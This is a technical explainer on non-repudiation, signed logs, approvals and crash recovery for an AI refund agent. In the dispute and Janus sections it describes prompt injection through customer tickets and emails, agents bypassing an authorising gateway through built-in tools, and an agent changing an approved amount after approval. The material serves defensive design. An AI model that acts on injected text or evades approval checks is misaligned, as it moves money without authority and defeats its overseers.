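Non-repudiation is harder to achieve than integrity and authentication, which only have to assure the recipient that a message is unchanged and came from its claimed sender. With non-repudiation, the recipient must also be able to convince a third party, who may suspect the recipient of forging the message.

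### Why a shared key cannot settle the dispute

Suppose the shop and the payment service share a secret key $K$, and the shop attaches a message authentication code (MAC) to each instruction $m$:

$$t = \text{MAC}_K(m)$$

The payment service computes the tag itself and compares it with the one it received. If they match, the payment company can conclude that the shop sent the instruction, because only the two companies have the key and it didn't make the tag itself. The judge can't rule out that the payment company wrote "refund 800 euros" and computed a valid tag, because the evidence would look exactly the same. Giving the judge the key would only confirm that one of the two companies made the tag.

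If the shop signs the instruction digitally, the payment service has only the shop's public key, so it can check the instruction but can't have forged it. The judge still has to accept that the public key belongs to the shop and that nobody else had the private key.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks a MAC on each user's message before it lets an agent use a tool. The gateway also issues a QR code containing a MAC as a receipt, to prove that a particular person authorised an action. Kodathala acknowledges that the MAC on each message lacks the third-party non-repudiation of a signature. The receipts have the same weakness, because the gateway creates them and stores every user's key. Whoever runs the gateway could produce a receipt for a message that the user never sent. All 25 forgeries in the test failed, but each used a wrong key, so the test did not cover forgery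 by someone with the right key.

Kodathala chose the QR code because it survives changes to the image. On average, 94 per cent of the codes still verified after changes such as compression, cropping and screenshots, while a signature over the image file failed after any change to the file. But a QR code can also contain a signature. An Ed25519 signature (a widely used type) takes up 64 bytes instead of the MAC's 16, so the code would be denser, but an outsider could check the signature without being able to forge one.

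### The Accountability Proof Block

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, uses signatures for individual decisions and a MAC for the log that stores them. The design is for an agent whose monitoring software has stopped it, for example because its behaviour has drifted too far from an approved baseline. The software may not lift a lasting halt itself. A registered person has to decide whether the agent resumes, stays stopped or gets a new baseline, and an Accountability Proof Block records the decision:

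$$\text{APB} = (E_s, D_h, \sigma_h)$$

$E_s$ is the evidence that the system assembles, including the time, the cause of the halt and a digest of the run so far. $D_h$ contains the person's identity, decision, reasons and scope. The person signs both with Ed25519:

$$\sigma_h = \text{Sign}_{sk}(\text{canon}(E_s) \,\|\, \text{canon}(D_h))$$

Here $sk$ is the person's private key, and canon writes the fields as bytes in a standard way.

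The non-repudiability theorem applies to any valid block that names a registered person whose key had not been revoked at the time. It states that an efficient attacker has only a negligible probability of producing a different decision on the same evidence that also verifies under that person's key. The proof assumes that Ed25519 signatures are unforgeable and that different contents always produce different bytes. Fernandez excludes stolen keys from the threat model.

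The theorem's wording is too strong, because the registered person can sign a second, different decision on the same evidence. The proof covers only an attacker who attaches the old signature to a changed decision. It is still useful because it means nobody can alter a decision after the person signs it. A verifier also rejects a second block for an event it has already accepted, but two verifiers with separate lists of accepted events could accept conflicting decisions.

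Each block in the log has a MAC computed with a secret key $K$ over the block, its sequence number and the previous MAC. An outsider can verify much less about the log than about a single block.

| Part | What an outsider can check | What the outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Somebody used the registered key on exactly this decision | The registry, and the person's control of the key |
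| Evidence | The same signature covers exactly this evidence | The system that assembled the evidence |
| Log | Nothing without $K$ | Whoever has $K$ to keep every block, in order |

Suppose one manager signs "deny" on Monday and another signs "resume" on Tuesday. An operator who has the MAC key $K$ can delete Monday's block and recompute the later MACs. Tuesday's signature is still valid, and the log still passes its check. Fernandez's software detected all 500 attempts to tamper with the log, but the simulated attacker didn't have $K$. For use across organisations, Fernandez suggests a Merkle tree and a public log.

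### An entry for every action

Keita and Homan's main proposal is that conferences should demand signed proof that an experiment produced the numbers in a paper. They extend the idea to agents. A *designation* is a rule that selects the actions an agent must account for, such as tool calls or file writes. A system provides *agent non-repudiation* if its record has an entry for every action the rule selects, and each entry binds together:

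1. The identity of the agent that acted.
2. The content, meaning the inputs and outputs observed at the time.
3. The position of the action in the session.

After the session, nobody, including the agent and its operator, can deny or change any of these without a verifier rejecting the record and locating the altered entry.

The hardest part is "every action", which requires the record to be complete. Keita and Homan say that no designated action may take effect before the system has committed an entry for it. They suggest hash chains, signatures, transparency logs, trusted hardware, and a sandbox with a *reference monitor*, a checkpoint that every action has to pass. Only the reference monitor directly meets the completeness requirement. Hash chains, signatures and transparency logs protect entries that already exist, and trusted hardware can help show an outsider that the monitor was running.

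Keita and Homan's own tool, K-Veritas, commits a log entry at the point where the agent calls a tool, before the action takes effect. An outside server, which receives only digests, signs the start and end of the chain of entries. Keita and Homan claim that this logs every designated action, but the claim can hold only for actions that pass through the recording point. They acknowledge that their software can't withstand someone who controls the operating system, as the shop does on its own machines.

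In Kodathala's tests of two agent runtimes that still had their built-in tools, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never went through the gateway meant to check it. The strongest remedy in the paper is to keep the credentials on the gateway. If only the gateway can log in to the payment service, the refund agent can't make a payment without going through it, and the gateway can write an entry before each payment.

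Writing the entry first conflicts with the second item in the definition, because an entry made before a payment can't contain the payment service's reply. The shop therefore needs two entries, like records 3 and 4 of the refund.

### What a signature made by software proves

A manager's signature on a refund form is some evidence that the manager read the form and agreed to it, but software can sign anything that reaches it. In Fernandez's main experiment, a threshold rule made all 1,800 signed decisions, and each one passed verification under a registered person's key. Similarly, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a valid access token proves that a request comes from a known runtime, but not that the operation fits the agent's current task.

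How reliably a signature identifies the key's holder depends on *key custody*, meaning who can use the private key. If the key is in the harness's memory, code that the agent runs may copy it. *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for agents that work across organisations, keeps the key in a separate kernel, which signs for the agent without revealing the key. Anyone who denies a signed action then has to claim that the kernel was compromised, and an investigator can check how well it was protected. The signature still doesn't show why the agent acted.

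### When the shop denies the refund

In the first version of the dispute, the payment company produces an instruction to refund 800 euros, signed with the agent's key. The judge checks the signature against the public key in the two companies' contract and finds it valid. The judge then rejects the shop's denial unless the shop can show that someone else used the key.

The shop may respond with its own signed log, which records a refund of 80 euros. This is weak evidence because the shop could have signed any amount. A signature is mainly evidence against the party that made it, so the shop needs something the payment company signed.

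### When someone has stolen the key

In the second version, the shop says that an intruder copied the agent's key and sent the instruction. The signature is valid either way, so the judge must consider how the shop stored the key and when the instruction was signed. The timing matters because the shop can *revoke* a key by announcing that nobody should accept it any longer.

In Fernandez's design, signatures made before a key is revoked remain valid and later ones fail. But this check uses the time written in the signed block, and a thief with the key can write any time there. The verifier also rejects blocks dated more than five minutes from its own clock, which limits backdating if it checks the block immediately. An auditor checking a year later can't apply that rule with the current time, because it would reject every genuine block too.

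*Notarized Agents* dates each entry by when a public log accepted it. Someone who steals a signing key can't backdate that time without help from the log's operator and the independent witnesses who countersign it.

Trusted time doesn't help with the period before anyone notices the theft. If the intruder copied the key at noon and the shop revoked it at three, an instruction logged at one o'clock passes every check. A shop that regrets a genuine refund could also falsely claim that its key was stolen. The contract therefore has to specify who pays for instructions sent before a theft is reported.

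Requiring two keys for large refunds makes theft harder. Fernandez's two-key version rejected all 2,000 attempts by an attacker with one key, but this protection disappears if both keys are on the same machine.

Revocation also doesn't recall an instruction that has already been sent. *TrustBound* (2026) gives the example of a travel business that pauses its agent after a $200 hotel payment times out. The payment may have gone through, or it may still be waiting at the provider and complete minutes later. The business has to find out which payments have already happened and whether any more can happen under the old authority.

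### When the agent has read hostile text

In the third version, a customer's ticket contains a false refund policy. The agent treats the policy as real and signs a request for 800 euros. Nobody has stolen a key, and every signature and log is genuine.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a similar case. A user asks an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox, and one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a finance agent without mentioning that the user allowed it only to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and cannot detect that text in a message caused the request. Security engineers call this a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into misusing its legitimate authority.

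The signature shows that the shop's agent sent the instruction. Whether the shop must bear the loss depends on the contract and the law. The question of who bears a loss can also arise without an attacker. *RAILS* (2026) points out that an agent with valid authorisation can pay an honest merchant, receive exactly what it ordered and still harm its user by ordering the wrong thing.

A signed limit would give the judge more evidence. Suppose the shop had given the payment company a signed statement that this key may refund no more than the price of an order. If order 4417 cost 80 euros, the payment company accepted an instruction the agent had no authority to give. Without that limit, the shop's best remaining evidence is the ticket, which could help it recover the money from the customer.

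### From a key to a responsible person or firm

A public key is only a number, so someone has to connect it to a party that can pay damages. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national identity system for agents in China, in which a signature connects the action to an agent and a credential connects the agent to the person behind it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes tracing each signature through a chain of delegated keys to a master key, which identifies a legal entity and its human principal.

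*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that agents currently have no registered legal identity through which the person behind them can be held accountable. It reports that some banks have begun blocking other companies' agents from customer accounts because they can't tell what the customer authorised. The shop can avoid much of this problem by listing the agent's public key in its contract with the payment company and accepting responsibility for instructions signed with the matching private key.

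The list of keys also needs protection. Fernandez registered a wrong public key for one person, and the verifier rejected all 1,000 of that person's genuine blocks. More dangerously, an attacker who registers their own key under someone else's name could sign as that person, and the verifier would accept the signature.

### Receipts from the receiving service

The shop still needs evidence against the payment company. In the protocol that *Notarized Agents* proposes, the service that receives an agent's request also signs a receipt for it:

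1. The service checks the agent's access token, which contains a public encryption key for the agent's owner.
2. It carries out the request or refuses it.
3. It writes a receipt with the outcome, the time, and digests of the request and the reply, and encrypts it so that only the owner can read it.
4. It signs the encrypted receipt and sends it to a public transparency log.

The token's issuer signs the owner's key as part of the token, so a dishonest agent can't substitute another key. The owner later searches the log for receipts that belong to the token. Excluding network delays, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. Each receipt was 467 bytes.

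Since the receipt contains only digests, the shop has to keep the original request and reply to show what they were. The shop also can't be sure of finding every receipt, because if a log returns only ten receipts out of twenty, those ten still pass every check. The larger obstacle is that services have little reason to take part, and the paper puts adoption in 2026 at zero. One of its suggestions is to pay services only if they issue receipts.

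### Who signs first

In this protocol, the payment service gets the shop's signed instruction before it has to sign a receipt, so it could act on the instruction and never send the receipt. If the service had to sign first, the shop could take the receipt and withhold the instruction. This is the *fair-exchange problem*, which *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) illustrates with two people who want to swap items online, each of whom may prefer to receive an item without sending one.

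Extra messages don't solve the problem, because whoever is due to send the last one already has everything they wanted and can withhold it. A trusted third party can solve it. In a typical protocol, the two sides first exchange signed promises and then their final signatures. If one side goes silent, the other can take the promises to the third party, which either completes the exchange or cancels it for both.

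*Cryptographic Choreographies* (2026) used automated verification to check a contract-signing protocol that involves a third party. The third party can never both complete and cancel the same contract. If one side has finished and the other has a valid contract, the first has one too. Both sides can always finish, as long as an attacker doesn't block contact with the third party forever. If one side stops responding, the third party doesn't need to know whether it cheated or crashed.

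This would probably be excessive for a refund of 80 euros. The shop's contract could instead require the payment company to send a signed receipt whenever the shop asks about an idempotency key. If the company refuses, the shop has its bank statement and a claim for breach of contract.

### What the EU AI Act requires of logs

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The purposes, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces, include identifying risks and substantial modifications, and monitoring the system after it goes on the market. *Article 19* requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, to keep the logs they control. They must keep them for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

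Neither article requires signatures, hash chains or any other cryptographic protection, so an ordinary database log could satisfy both. *Notarized Agents* suggests that signed receipts would spread if the European Commission specified a format for them.

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation published on 24 July postponed them (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by EU product law, such as AI in medical devices. The refund agent would probably fall into neither group. The text from the Council of the EU (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. It also exempts systems whose type and model are already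 lawfully on the market before the relevant date, as long as their design doesn't change significantly.

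## Adding cryptographic evidence to a fault-tolerant design

A refund agent that should survive crashes and leave evidence for a dispute needs two sets of mechanisms around the same payment. The log, retries and idempotency key keep the refund correct when machines fail. The hash chain, signatures and anchor make later changes to the record detectable. The two sets work together fairly well, but only if their steps run in the right order, because the harness can crash between any two of them.

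### One refund in five steps

Suppose the harness handles the refund on order 4417 like this:

1. *Intent*: The harness writes "refund 80 euros, order 4417, key refund-4417-1" to the log, chains the entry to the previous one, signs it and waits until the disk confirms the write.
2. *Check*: A separate program, the checker, compares the amount with the price of the order and adds a signed approval of exactly that entry.
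3. *Payment*: The harness sends the instruction to the payment service with the idempotency key from the intent.
4. *Result*: The harness adds the payment service's reply to the log and signs the entry.
5. *Anchor*: The harness sends the latest digest to the shop's accountant.

After a crash, the harness has only the log to go by.

| Moment of the crash | Entries in the log | What the harness can conclude | What it does next |
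|---|---|---|---|
| While writing the intent | None, or half an entry | No money has gone out | Starts again from the ticket |
| After the intent | Intent | No money has gone out, because there is no approval | Asks the checker |
| After the approval, before the call | Intent, approval | The money may or may not have gone out | Contacts the payment service |
| After the call, before the result | Intent, approval | The money may or may not have gone out | Contacts the payment service |
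| After the result | Intent, approval, result | The payment service reported a refund | Sends the digest |
| After the anchor | Intent, approval, result | The accountant may or may not have the digest | Sends the digest again |

A crash just before the payment call leaves the same log as a crash just after it, and signatures don't distinguish the two. A restarted harness should still check the chain and every signature before it sends anything, because it makes payments based on the log. Otherwise, someone who can edit the log could add an intent and have the recovery code pay it.

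### Closing the gap around the payment

If the harness recorded only the intent, the log would never show whether a payment had followed. If it recorded only the result, a crash between the payment and the log entry would leave no record of the payment, and the restarted harness would pay again. Recording both reduces the uncertainty but can't eliminate it, because the payment and the log entry happen on different companies' machines. *L3M* (2026), which describes a harness that logs every action before starting it, acknowledges that if the harness crashes before recording the result, somebody still has to reconcile the call or safely retry it.

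The log therefore needs a way to record that an outcome is unknown. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a call with no recorded result after a crash gets the placeholder "outcome unknown, check before repeating". Even a call that never started gets this label, which is cautious but not false.

The payment service can resolve the uncertainty because it has its own record of what it did. The idempotency key prevents a second payment, but the runtime has to query the service to find out whether the first one happened. Xu tested this by removing only the query from the full runtime and then crashing the runtime after an action had taken effect. No action happened twice, but all 100 outcomes stayed ambiguous, compared with none when the query was restored.

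Querying the payment service can still lead to a duplicate refund if the original call is in transit. Suppose the call times out but reaches the service 90 seconds later. A query after ten seconds correctly finds no refund, so the harness sends a new one, and the customer gets both. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* proves that checking alone cannot prevent this without a known limit on the delay. Until a late call arrives, the harness cannot distinguish it from a lost one, so a harness that resends lost calls will also resend late ones.

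In the paper's simulations, six leading models duplicated the action in 56 per cent of such cases. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a rule to wait an hour before checking still resulted in duplicates in 16 per cent of runs. Resending with the original key caused no duplicates in 432 cases. The harness should therefore resend with the same key instead of relying on a negative answer from a check.

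The harness should also choose the key itself. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) warns against relying only on identifiers that the model supplies and against deriving identifiers from the content of a request. If the shop computed the key from the order and the amount, two genuine refunds of 80 euros on one order would share a key, and the customer would never receive the second. A refund number that the harness assigns once and writes into the intent avoids both problems.

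*Nexus* (2026) tested this combination on a small scale. The experimenters crashed an agent after an outside service had saved the third of six actions but before the agent recorded it. With a journal and duplicate detection at the service, all six runs finished, with 36 actions in total and no duplicates.

### Receipts with a durability flag

The first step requires the disk to confirm the write. An operating system normally keeps new data in memory for a while, where it survives a crash of the harness but not a power failure. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, argues that a system must state accurately which of these failures a write will survive. If the system releases a decision before any durable write, a crash at that moment erases the evidence, and cryptography cannot recover it.

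Beshane's prototype checks a request against a policy, logs the decision and returns a signed receipt. The receipt contains the record's digest, its sequence number and a durability flag. In the fast mode, the flag is "false" because the data may still be in memory. In the two slower modes, the prototype forces the data to disk before it returns "true".

If a write fails, the prototype stops accepting requests, because continuing would leave a gap in the sequence numbers that would later look like a deleted record. After a restart, it removes an incomplete last entry, but it will not open a log if a complete entry is damaged or a number is missing. If a request is repeated, the prototype returns the original decision without adding a second record.

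Beshane tested the recovery code on logs that were incomplete, damaged or had gaps, but reports no experiment that killed the running process. The design doesn't defend against an administrator who replaces the code, keys and logs together, a return to an older valid copy, a signer who keeps two versions of the log, or an action that never goes through the prototype. The durability flag also relies on the disk to report writes correctly, and some disks confirm writes before making them.

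### Janus

*Janus* (Arslan, 2026) follows a rule of "evidence before effect", under which the agent's request, the verdict and any human approval must be durably stored in a signed, hash-chained log before the action can go out. An auditor with a copy of the log and one public key can later recompute every verdict.

Janus can enforce this rule on only one of its two paths. If tool calls go through its proxy, the proxy holds each call until the log is complete. If the agent uses the Python library instead, the agent's own software performs the action after Janus approves it, and nothing stops that software from acting even if Janus refuses.

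Arslan's crash tests are much more thorough than Beshane's. They killed the coordinating process at every transition in a set of scenarios, 144 times in one setup and 81 in another, and each resumed run reached the same outcome as an uninterrupted one. A separate test killed and restarted the log writer 81,033 times over 72 hours without an integrity violation.

The proxy may still deliver an action twice. It records an idempotency key but does not forward it to the tool, so a tool that crashes during delivery may receive the same call again. A shop that used Janus for refunds would have to change this.

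Arslan also found a serious flaw in the approvals. An agent could ask for approval of 100, change the amount to 1,000,000 while the request was pending, and have the approval count for the new amount. An ordinary restart could also misapply an approval, because Janus kept the pending request only in memory. After a crash, it applied the approval to whatever the agent asked for next. The audit accepted such histories because each entry was well formed on its own. Arslan's first fix tied each approval to the exact request, but later reviews found five ways around it, which a further version closed. In the refund design, the checker signs a digest of the intent to prevent the same kind of substitution.

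Janus excludes two problems that matter for the shop. It has no anchor, so whoever has the log's signing key can write a consistent false history. It also checks only the amount that the agent declares. In one test, hostile text led a model to read a loan request for 40,000 euros as 4,000. When Arslan replaced the approving model with a program that approved everything, Janus paid the 4,000 euros.

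### One gateway for every payment

Janus's library path is weak because the agent's software can act without permission. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) removes that ability. A single gateway makes every authorisation decision, and a separate component, the *effector*, has the only credentials that can change anything. Before each change, the effector must obtain a sealed acknowledgment from the recorder. Every change therefore has an earlier record, provided that nobody else has the credentials and nobody has stolen the recorder's key.

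A record does not prove that a payment was made, because the effector can crash after the acknowledgment but before paying. This design therefore still needs the query to the payment service. Arslan points out that Rhodes and Kang didn't test the ordering under crashes. Their validator rejected all 20,000 simulated attacks, but these attacks either broke the hash chain or lacked a gateway decision, so the design guaranteed they would be rejected.

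Their security proof is useful because it puts attacks and ordinary failures into one sum. In simplified form, the probability that an attacker gets an invalid run accepted is at most

$$\varepsilon_{\text{crypto}} + \varepsilon_{\text{trace}} + \varepsilon_{\text{dep}} + \varepsilon_{\text{clock}}$$

The first term, the chance of forging a signature or breaking the hash function, is negligible. The others are the chances that an action goes unrecorded, that the record omits an input, and that the recorder's clock runs backwards. If leaked credentials let one action in 10,000 go unrecorded, the bound is at least one in 10,000, however strong the signatures are.

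The proof covers only a single logical gateway. If a shop keeps its payment credentials in such a gateway, it can't pay refunds while the gateway is down.

### Telling a crash from a truncation

Recovery code usually deletes a half-written last entry, because the most common cause is a crash during the write. An attacker can exploit this. If the employee wants to remove the result of a refund, they can cut off the log file in the middle of that entry, and the harness will delete the incomplete entry on the next restart.

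The two cases differ in whether the harness had already confirmed the entry to somebody. If the harness crashed before the disk confirmed the write, nobody should have a receipt for that entry. But if the accountant has a signed receipt for entry 4 with the durability flag set, and the log ends at entry 3, a harness crash does not explain the loss. Either the disk confirmed a write it had not made, or somebody removed the entry.

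Even then, the shop shouldn't accuse anyone too quickly. In one of Arslan's tests, a standby process on the same computer took over after Arslan killed the main one, and one acknowledged write in 40 was missing. A shop with such a standby could see the same evidence after a failure that involved no wrongdoing. The shop can make an investigation easier by copying the fragment to a separate file before cutting it off, and by adding a signed entry about the repair.

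Verification software can make the same mistake as recovery code. The verifier in Janus originally accepted an exported log with its end cut off, yet it scored perfectly on Arslan's test suite, which removed pieces only from the middle. The corrected verifier checks a signature over the full list of segments. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a proposed format for records of agents' decisions, allows a claim that a log has not been shortened, but only relative to a digest that an independent witness has signed.

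### When the signing service fails

If the harness can't sign an intent, it can stop paying refunds or pay them without evidence. Stopping protects the evidence but makes the whole system less available, because every refund now needs two services to work. If the payment and signing services are each available 99.9 per cent of the time and fail independently, both are available for

$$0.999 \times 0.999 = 0.998$$

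or 99.8 per cent of the time. The expected downtime doubles from about 9 to 17.5 hours a year. A second signing service would bring the total back to almost 99.9 per cent, but it would also give an intruder another machine from which to steal a key.

Most outages are accidental, but if the system pays refunds without evidence during an outage, an attacker who can cause one could get refunds that leave no signed record. For a shop, queuing refunds during an outage is probably the best compromise, because few customers mind if a refund arrives two hours late.

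The same rule does not work for the result. The payment has already happened, like the actions that Xu's runtime left unresolved, and refusing to finish can't bring the 80 euros back. The harness should save the unsigned reply, sign it when the service returns, and record the time of signing so that nobody mistakes the entry for one signed on the day of the payment.

### Lost keys, erasure and late anchors

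Cryptography also adds new operational faults. If a disk failure destroys the harness's private key, the public key still verifies the old entries, but the harness can't sign new ones. In Janus, each new key appears in a part of the log signed with the previous key, so an auditor can follow the sequence from the first key. If the old key is lost, the new key can't be introduced this way, and the shop has to establish it by other means, such as a letter to the payment company and the accountant. A backup prevents this but gives an intruder a second copy to steal.

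Erasure conflicts even more directly with a tamper-evident log. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a customer can ask a company to delete personal data, although the company may keep what the law requires, such as tax records. If the shop deletes the customer's ticket from a hash chain, the chain no longer verifies. Janus allows the log to store only an encrypted version of the ticket, so the operator can destroy the decryption key to make the text unreadable while keeping the chain intact.

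For this to count as erasure, the shop must also destroy every backup of the key, but protecting against crashes is a reason to make many backups. Digests can also reveal data that should have been erased because, as Beshane notes, hashing doesn't hide a value with few possibilities. Anyone could compute the digests of all refunds between 1 and 1,000 euros and find the match, unless the shop adds a random number to the data before hashing and deletes that number along with the key.

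An anchor can be late because the accountant's mail server is down. If the harness waits for the anchor, an outage at another outside service can stop refunds. If it doesn't wait, the unanchored part of the log grows during the outage. The shop might let small refunds continue and hold large ones until the accountant confirms a digest.

### Measured overheads

The delays below come from different machines and workloads, so they show orders of magnitude and can't rank the designs.

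| Design | What it does for each action | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Beshane, fast mode | Signs and logs, without forcing the data to disk | 0.14 ms |
| Beshane, durable modes | Signs, logs and forces the data to disk | 16 ms |
| Rhodes and Kang | Gateway decision and sealed record | About 2.7 ms |
| Arslan, one action at a time | Verdict and durable record | 5.4 ms |
| Arslan, 256 at a time | Verdict and durable record | 66 ms |

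Most of Beshane's delay comes from the disk. The durable modes took about 4 milliseconds with one request at a time and 16 with four, because the requests queue for a single log. Throughput fell from about 27,000 records a second to about 240, which is still more than 20 million a day and far beyond what a shop needs for refunds. In Janus, evaluating the rules took at most 0.02 milliseconds, and reading the log took most of the time. Arslan warns that the virtual disk in these measurements may have confirmed writes too early, so a real disk could be slower.

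Xu found a larger difference in the slowest cases than in typical ones. On Windows, the slowest 5 per cent of actions took at least 1.3 seconds longer than in the simplest version. Each action also needed about 10 kilobytes of extra storage.

### Different fault assumptions for different components

Designing every component for Byzantine faults would take $3f+1$ copies of each. Several older designs reduce this number by making strong assumptions about a small part of the system. (LogAct's separation of voters and executor follows a similar idea.)

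*Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) gives each machine a small trusted log. The machine can add any entry, but the log signs each entry with its position and never assigns one position to two entries. Other machines accept only messages with a signed position, so a hostile machine can still make a false claim, but it has to send the same claim to all of them. Because this prevents equivocation, $2f+1$ copies are enough for Byzantine agreement. In the shop, such a log would stop a compromised harness from showing the accountant and the payment company different versions of entry 4, but the harness could still show both of them 80 euros when it had paid 800.

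*Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services*, by Yin, Martin and colleagues (2003; not the Yin of the wallet agent), divides the machines by task. Agreeing on the order of requests takes $3f+1$ machines, but executing them takes only $2g+1$, where $g$ is the number of faulty machines among those that execute. This saves money when execution is the expensive part, as it is with language models. To survive one faulty machine in each group, the shop would need four cheap machines to put the tickets in order and three to run the model. However, the executing copies must give matching answers, which language models often don't.

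XFT, short for "cross fault tolerance", makes an assumption about the attacker instead. Liu, Viotti and colleagues (2016), in *XFT*, argue that an attacker who controls some machines rarely also controls the network between the others. Their protocol uses $2t+1$ machines, as many as an ordinary crash-tolerant one. The copies stay consistent if no machine is hostile, or if

$$b + c + p \le t$$

where $b$ machines are hostile, $c$ have crashed and $p$ are correct but cut off from the rest. With five machines, $t$ is 2, so the system survives one hostile machine and one crash. If a third machine loses its connection at the same time, the copies may diverge.

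That assumption is often reasonable for a company whose machines are in several data centres. It is weaker against a patient attacker, who doesn't have to control the network and can take over one machine, then wait until a second has crashed and a third is unreachable.

### Trusted hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. It can also sign a statement identifying the program it is running. If the refund harness ran inside one, an auditor could verify that unmodified harness code had written an entry. This check would expose an employee who had changed the code to record 80 euros and pay 800.

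The statement doesn't prove that the code is correct, that the ticket was truthful or that any money moved. The owner can still switch the machine off or withhold its messages. The shop also has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have extracted keys from such processors.

*A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) shows how an old signed statement can cause trouble. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip that accumulates digests and signs the result on request. Sokolov included the digest of an agent's recorded outcome in the signed statement and sent the statement to Veraison, an open-source program that checks such statements. Veraison rejected it when Sokolov replaced the outcome or changed one byte of the signature.

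But the checking software accepted a genuine old statement in a new session. Each session has a fresh random number to prevent this. The TPM had signed the old session's number as part of the statement, but the software never compared it with the new one. After a small fix, the software rejected the replay. Sokolov used a simulated TPM, so the experiment doesn't show how a real chip behaves, but a real chip would not have prevented this flaw because it was in the checking software.

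### Verifiable traces of web connections

Trusted hardware on the shop's machine reveals little about what the payment company replied. A recording of the encrypted connection doesn't prove what it replied either, because both ends share the keys and the shop could have forged the reply. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with *Web Proofs*. An outside notary helps set up and run the connection, so the agent's host, here the shop, doesn't have all the keys and can't invent the payment company's replies. The notary signs a commitment to the conversation without being able to read it, and the shop can later reveal selected parts.

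A shop could use this to prove that the payment service had returned "800 euros paid". The service wouldn't have to sign receipts or change its servers, which is an advantage because most companies have no reason to cooperate.

The proof establishes what the service sent but doesn't show that it was true. Grigor and colleagues assume that outside services behave correctly and don't collude with the host. The host can delay or suppress results, or run the agent several times and present only the answer it prefers. Nothing protects against replay either, so the shop could show a genuine "payment pending" from Monday and hide Tuesday's "paid". Anyone who steals the notary's key can forge proofs.

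With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a direct call took 1.8 seconds and the first notarised call took 2.5. The 32nd call in a conversation took 6.6 seconds, because each call resends the whole conversation. Routing calls through trusted hardware took only 2.0 seconds, but that hardware handles the unencrypted text. A query about a refund is short, so the shop could notarise just the payment service's answers, and perhaps only for large amounts.

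### A boundary statement for the refund system

The shop can now write down what its design assumes. The table describes the five steps, except that the payment credentials are now in a gateway that pays only approved intents, up to the price of the order. The table covers refunds through the payment service, but not vouchers, replacement items or discounts. The shop does not use trusted hardware or notarised connections.

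| Component | Faults tolerated | Attacker powers assumed absent | Evidence left | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Wrong amounts, misread tickets, hostile text | None, since any output may be hostile | The proposed refund in the signed intent | Does not apply, but wrong refunds within the limit still go out |
| Harness | Crashes at any step, lost replies | Running code on its machine | Signed intents and results | The intruder can sign false entries and request refunds within the limit |
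| Checker and gateway | Crashes, during which refunds wait | Changing the limit or copying the payment credentials | A signed approval for each intent | The attacker can pay any amount, and only the payment service's accounts reveal it |
| Log storage | Crashes, half-written last entries, and edits to anchored entries, which the shop can detect but not undo | Destroying the log and all its backups | The hash chain | Only the accountant's digests and the payment service's accounts remain |
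| Signing keys | Outages, during which refunds wait | Copying a key | Public keys and dated notices of revocation | Unanchored entries and all entries after the theft are in doubt |
| Payment service | Delays, crashes, repeated requests | Falsifying its accounts or ignoring idempotency keys | Its replies and the shop's bank statement | The customer may receive two refunds, which the bank statement reveals |
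| Accountant | Late or repeated digests | Colluding with the shop's management | Dated digests | Management can rewrite old entries, and the accountant's digests will match |
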